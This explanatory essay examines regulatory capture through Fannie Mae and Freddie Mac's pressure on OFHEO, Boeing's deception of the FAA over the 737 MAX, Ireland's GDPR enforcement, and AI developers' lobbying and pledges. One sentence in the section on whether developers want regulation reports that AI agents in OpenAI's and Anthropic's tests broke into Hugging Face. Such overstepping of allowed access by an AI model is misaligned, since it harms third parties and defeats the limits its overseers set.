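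OFHEO was part of the federal housing department, but its director could act against the companies without the housing secretary's approval. Its weak point was funding, because Congress had to approve its spending every year even though fees from the two companies covered its costs. Other financial regulators did not face this requirement, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of GSE Oversight* (Nott and Jickling, 2005). GAO's *Federal Housing Enterprises* (1997) reports that OFHEO had a budget of about $15.5 million and some 85 professional staff that year. The companies had obligations of $1.5 trillion, or nearly $18 billion for each of OFHEO's professional staff. OFHEO had planned to examine the companies' six main risks every two years but was taking three or four, largely because it had too few examiners.

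The companies spent $170 million on lobbying over about a decade, according to the Center for Public Integrity. That is about $17 million a year, more than OFHEO's 1997 budget. Freddie Mac's lobbyists also held more than 75 fundraising events in 18 months for members of one House committee, KALW (2008) reports. Freddie Mac later paid the Federal Election Commission a record $3.8 million fine.

These sums show how hard the companies tried, but not what they achieved. There is better evidence that Fannie Mae attacked OFHEO directly while OFHEO was examining its accounts. OFHEO (2006) found that senior managers had told the company's lobbyists to use their contacts in Congress to start an investigation of OFHEO, and to get a clause into a spending bill that would cut the agency's funding until it had a new director. A senator sent the housing department's inspector general a letter that the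 lobbyists had apparently drafted.

OFHEO was a party to this dispute and had reason to present itself as the victim, but its investigators had reviewed nearly 8 million pages of documents, and Fannie Mae agreed to a $400 million penalty the same day. The examination also found that Fannie Mae had overstated its income and capital by an estimated $10.6 billion, partly so that executives would get their bonuses.

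The attack did not stop the examination, and the companies' earlier influence on OFHEO's budget and powers probably did more damage. James Lockhart, OFHEO's last director, said in *Testimony of James B. Lockhart* (2010) that the companies' strong relationship with Congress had held back the agency's early growth. The 1992 law also fixed very low requirements for capital, the money a company must have to absorb losses. A company needed only $4.5 billion of capital to guarantee $1 trillion of mortgages. Lockhart quoted an email in which a senior Fannie Mae executive recalled that the company used to "be able to write, or have written rules that worked for us".

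Lobbying was only one cause of OFHEO's failures. Its main rule on capital was due in December 1994 but did not appear until September 2001. GAO blamed the delay up to 1997 mainly on the complexity of the financial model the law required and on OFHEO's decision to build its own model instead of adapting an existing one. In 2003 and 2004 Congress considered four bills to replace OFHEO and passed none. The companies had opposed reform for years, but the reformers also disagreed with one another, and the Treasury rejected one House draft as too weak.

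OFHEO restrained Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after their accounting scandals. It froze the growth of Fannie Mae's own mortgage holdings in 2006, persuaded Freddie Mac to accept a similar limit, and kept a requirement that both hold 30 per cent more capital than the legal minimum. When the mortgage market weakened in the summer of 2007, the companies and some members of Congress pressed OFHEO to lift these limits, and it refused. Lockhart believes the freeze prevented tens of billions of dollars in losses, though he is judging his own policy.

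Congress finally replaced OFHEO with a stronger regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, in July 2008. The government had to take control of both companies 38 days later. A month before the takeover, their published accounts had shown capital comfortably above the legal requirements.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the two companies had used their political power for decades "to ward off effective regulation", though it did not consider them a primary cause of the financial crisis. It also found that other financial regulators had ample powers and chose not to use them, so a stronger statute might not have been enough for OFHEO.

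### Doing the regulator's work: Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the work. The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. From 2009, Boeing selected which of its employees acted for the FAA. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw about 1,500 of these employees.

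The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators blamed engineering failures, deception by Boeing and serious errors in government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

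Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed did not know this. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the officials, and it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

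Delegation made the danger easier for the FAA to miss. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged that the result would have been catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none of them told the agency. Their careers depended on Boeing, and in a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

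The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) also criticises the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". Delegation can't excuse the FAA's decision to let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash while Boeing worked on a software fix. The FAA itself estimated that without the fix there could be as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime.

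The deception is a documented case of a company misleading its regulator. The growth of delegation is harder to classify. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and Congress granted it in a law passed weeks before the first crash. But Congress also wanted to save money and speed up approvals, and the law came too late to affect the approval of the 737 MAX.

In December 2020 Congress tightened the system without ending it. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer selects for this work. It can't delegate a decision on a critical feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if they knowingly fail to do so. The FAA took back the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019 but returned part of that work to Boeing in September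 2025.

AI regulators depend on developers from the start, because developers run most of the tests on their own models. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, points out a further conflict of interest, which is that a regulator needs a lot of computing power to test AI systems, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose own AI products it would have to oversee. Consultants could cause a similar problem, since some consulting firms have worked for a regulator and the companies it regulates at the same time.

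### Choosing the regulator: Ireland

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main EU office leads most cases against it. Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have that office in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises them for the whole EU. Other countries' authorities can object to its draft decisions. If the authorities can't agree, a board of all the national authorities settles the dispute by vote.

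The board's decisions led to much larger fines in four cases, all involving Meta's services:

| Case | Time taken | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp: what it told users about their data | December 2018 to September 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook: legal basis for personalised advertising | May 2018 to December 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
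| Instagram: legal basis for personalised advertising | May 2018 to December 2022 | €18–23 million | €180 million |
| Facebook: sending data to the United States | August 2020 to May 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

Ireland proposed fines of at most €109 million in total, but the final fines came to about €1.8 billion, nearly 17 times as much. The last case stemmed from a 2013 complaint by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems.

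By the start of 2026, Ireland's data protection authority had imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 and collected about €20 million, or 0.5 per cent. Companies have appealed against most of the large fines, and the authority can't collect them until the courts have ruled. Companies have a right to appeal, but Meta has had the use of the money in the meantime.

There is little evidence that the companies chose Ireland for its data regulator. Google opened its European headquarters there in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, long before the GDPR, and low taxes were a major attraction. There is also no public evidence that Irish ministers told the regulator to be lenient with them. But ten companies, many of them American technology firms, pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax, so the government has its own reasons not to upset them. A regulator with limited staff may also be slow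 because the companies it regulates have excellent lawyers.

More recent decisions suggest that the Irish authority has become stricter. Its fines of €310 million on LinkedIn in 2024 and €530 million on TikTok in 2025 drew no objections from the other authorities. In September 2025, the Irish government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Meta lobbyist, as one of the authority's three commissioners. She may know better than most officials what to ask Meta, but her appointment gave critics a new reason to doubt the authority's independence.

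### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, included the July 2026 delay to the AI Act's high-risk duties. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. A European Commission spokesman promptly ruled one out, but in November the Commission proposed delays of up to 16 months.

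The United States applied pressure too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Five days after the Commission's proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that softer digital rules would help them get a deal on steel and aluminium. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, estimated in October 2025 that the technology industry spent €151 million a year lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023.

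None of this proves that companies or Washington caused the delay, though lobbying may well have affected its length. Officials had enough reasons of their own to propose one. The technical standards were late, as the Commission said, and the Swedish prime minister and Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had also called for a pause. The companies' letter had asked for the pause to cover general-purpose models as well, but, as Christoph points out, the proposal left the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on those models unchanged. The delay therefore helped companies that sell AI for hiring or credit decisions more directly than it helped frontier developers.

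### Threats to leave and political spending

In 2022 OpenAI lobbied EU officials on the original AI Act with a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine obtained the paper in 2023. The final act did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which was what OpenAI had wanted, but it created separate duties for them.

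While legislators were still negotiating the act in May 2023, Sam Altman said that OpenAI might have to stop operating in the EU if it could not comply. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Meta went further in 2024, when it withheld from the EU a model that could process images and blamed unpredictable regulation. A company may withhold a product to gain bargaining power, or because it really doesn't know whether the product is legal. If it later launches the product under the same law, the law was probably less of an obstacle than it had seemed. Meta introduced a limited version of its AI assistant in the EU in March 2025.

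In the United States, AI investors and executives have put large sums into elections. Leading the Future, a political group that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns, raised about $125 million in 2025, more than twice the reported budget of the EU AI Office. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million of it. The group wants a single national framework in place of separate state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Such spending can influence legislators without leaving a record, because a legislator who has seen a colleague targeted may avoid the subject.

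However, developers fund both sides of the debate over AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

### Do the developers want to be regulated?

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic backed some binding rules, including state safety laws. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) also describes pledges the companies' leaders made that September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry must improve its most capable models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators permanent access equivalent to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

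One explanation is that developers sincerely want regulation. A developer that slows down alone may lose its position to a rival without making anyone safer, so a cautious developer has good reason to want a law that binds every developer. Some of Anthropic's conduct supports this explanation. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and published the break-ins it found, although doing so was bound to embarrass it.

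The other explanation is that the companies expect regulation anyway and want to shape it. A large developer can accept rules that it already follows, particularly if they are expensive for smaller rivals or replace stricter state laws. In 2024, for example, Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend a bill on frontier models by removing a proposed state office for these models and limiting the attorney general's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislators removed the office and narrowed the power, and Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it.

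Anthropic argued that a new, inexperienced office might write bad rules. This is a reasonable concern, since the EU AI Office struggles to hire specialists, but the changes Anthropic proposed would have left California with a weaker regulator. Developers also have strong financial reasons to avoid delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

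Both explanations can be true of the same company, and even of the same person. They are easiest to tell apart when safety and profit conflict. A company that mainly wants safety should support giving the regulator the power to block the company's releases and a budget large enough to use it, and should keep supporting the law after the regulator delays one of its products. A company that mainly wants to shape the rules would be more likely to support duties to publish and report, and to oppose any power to stop a release. Opposition to one badly drafted bill would be weak evidence for either explanation.

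If a company publicly calls for strict rules while its lobbyists or trade association privately ask for weaker ones, the private requests are better evidence of what it wants. Outsiders can compare the two only where the law requires officials to release what companies send them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for the pledges. A company should name the person responsible for a decision, give a date, publish a number that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop a system. At most laboratories, they write, outsiders can only ask, warn or publish. Permanent access would help evaluators find problems but would not let them stop a release.

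### Counter-measures

One way governments have tried to protect regulators from this kind of pressure is to fund them outside the yearly budget, as Congress did when it replaced OFHEO. Companies then lose their annual chance to have the regulator's money cut, but the legislature can still change the funding law. The US consumer finance regulator, for example, gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal maximum. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, and a year later Congress cut the maximum by almost half.

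Industry fees can also give a regulator new obligations to the companies that pay them. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that company fees paid for 65 per cent of the work of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The FDA negotiates with the industry every five years over how to use the money, and then reports to the companies on whether it has met its deadlines. Companies would have less say if the legislature set the fee.

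Cooling-off periods stop officials from moving straight to a company they regulated, or from representing it before their old colleagues. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. In aviation, Congress bars former FAA inspectors from representing companies before the agency for two years after they leave, and it extended the rule to engineers after the 737 MAX crashes. The AI Now Institute warns that such limits can make it harder to hire good people, especially in fast-moving technical fields. Hiring would be hardest for an AI regulator that already pays far less than the laboratories, so it might have to pay former staff during the cooling-off period.

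Deadlines address delay more directly. From April 2027, a new EU regulation will give data protection authorities 15 months for most cross-border investigations and up to 12 more for complex ones. The Facebook advertising case took four years and seven months. But there needs to be a consequence for missing a deadline, as OFHEO missed its own by almost seven years. That consequence can also favour the company. In Poland, a company's own reading of the AI law prevails if the commission doesn't reply in time.

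The EU has also centralised some enforcement. The Commission itself fines providers of general-purpose models, so Christoph expects the AI Act to avoid the fragmentation that slowed GDPR enforcement across 27 national authorities. But central enforcement gives lobbyists and foreign governments a single body to pressure. The Commission also proposes changes to the AI Act and negotiates tariffs with Washington, which could respond to a fine on an American developer by withholding concessions on European steel.
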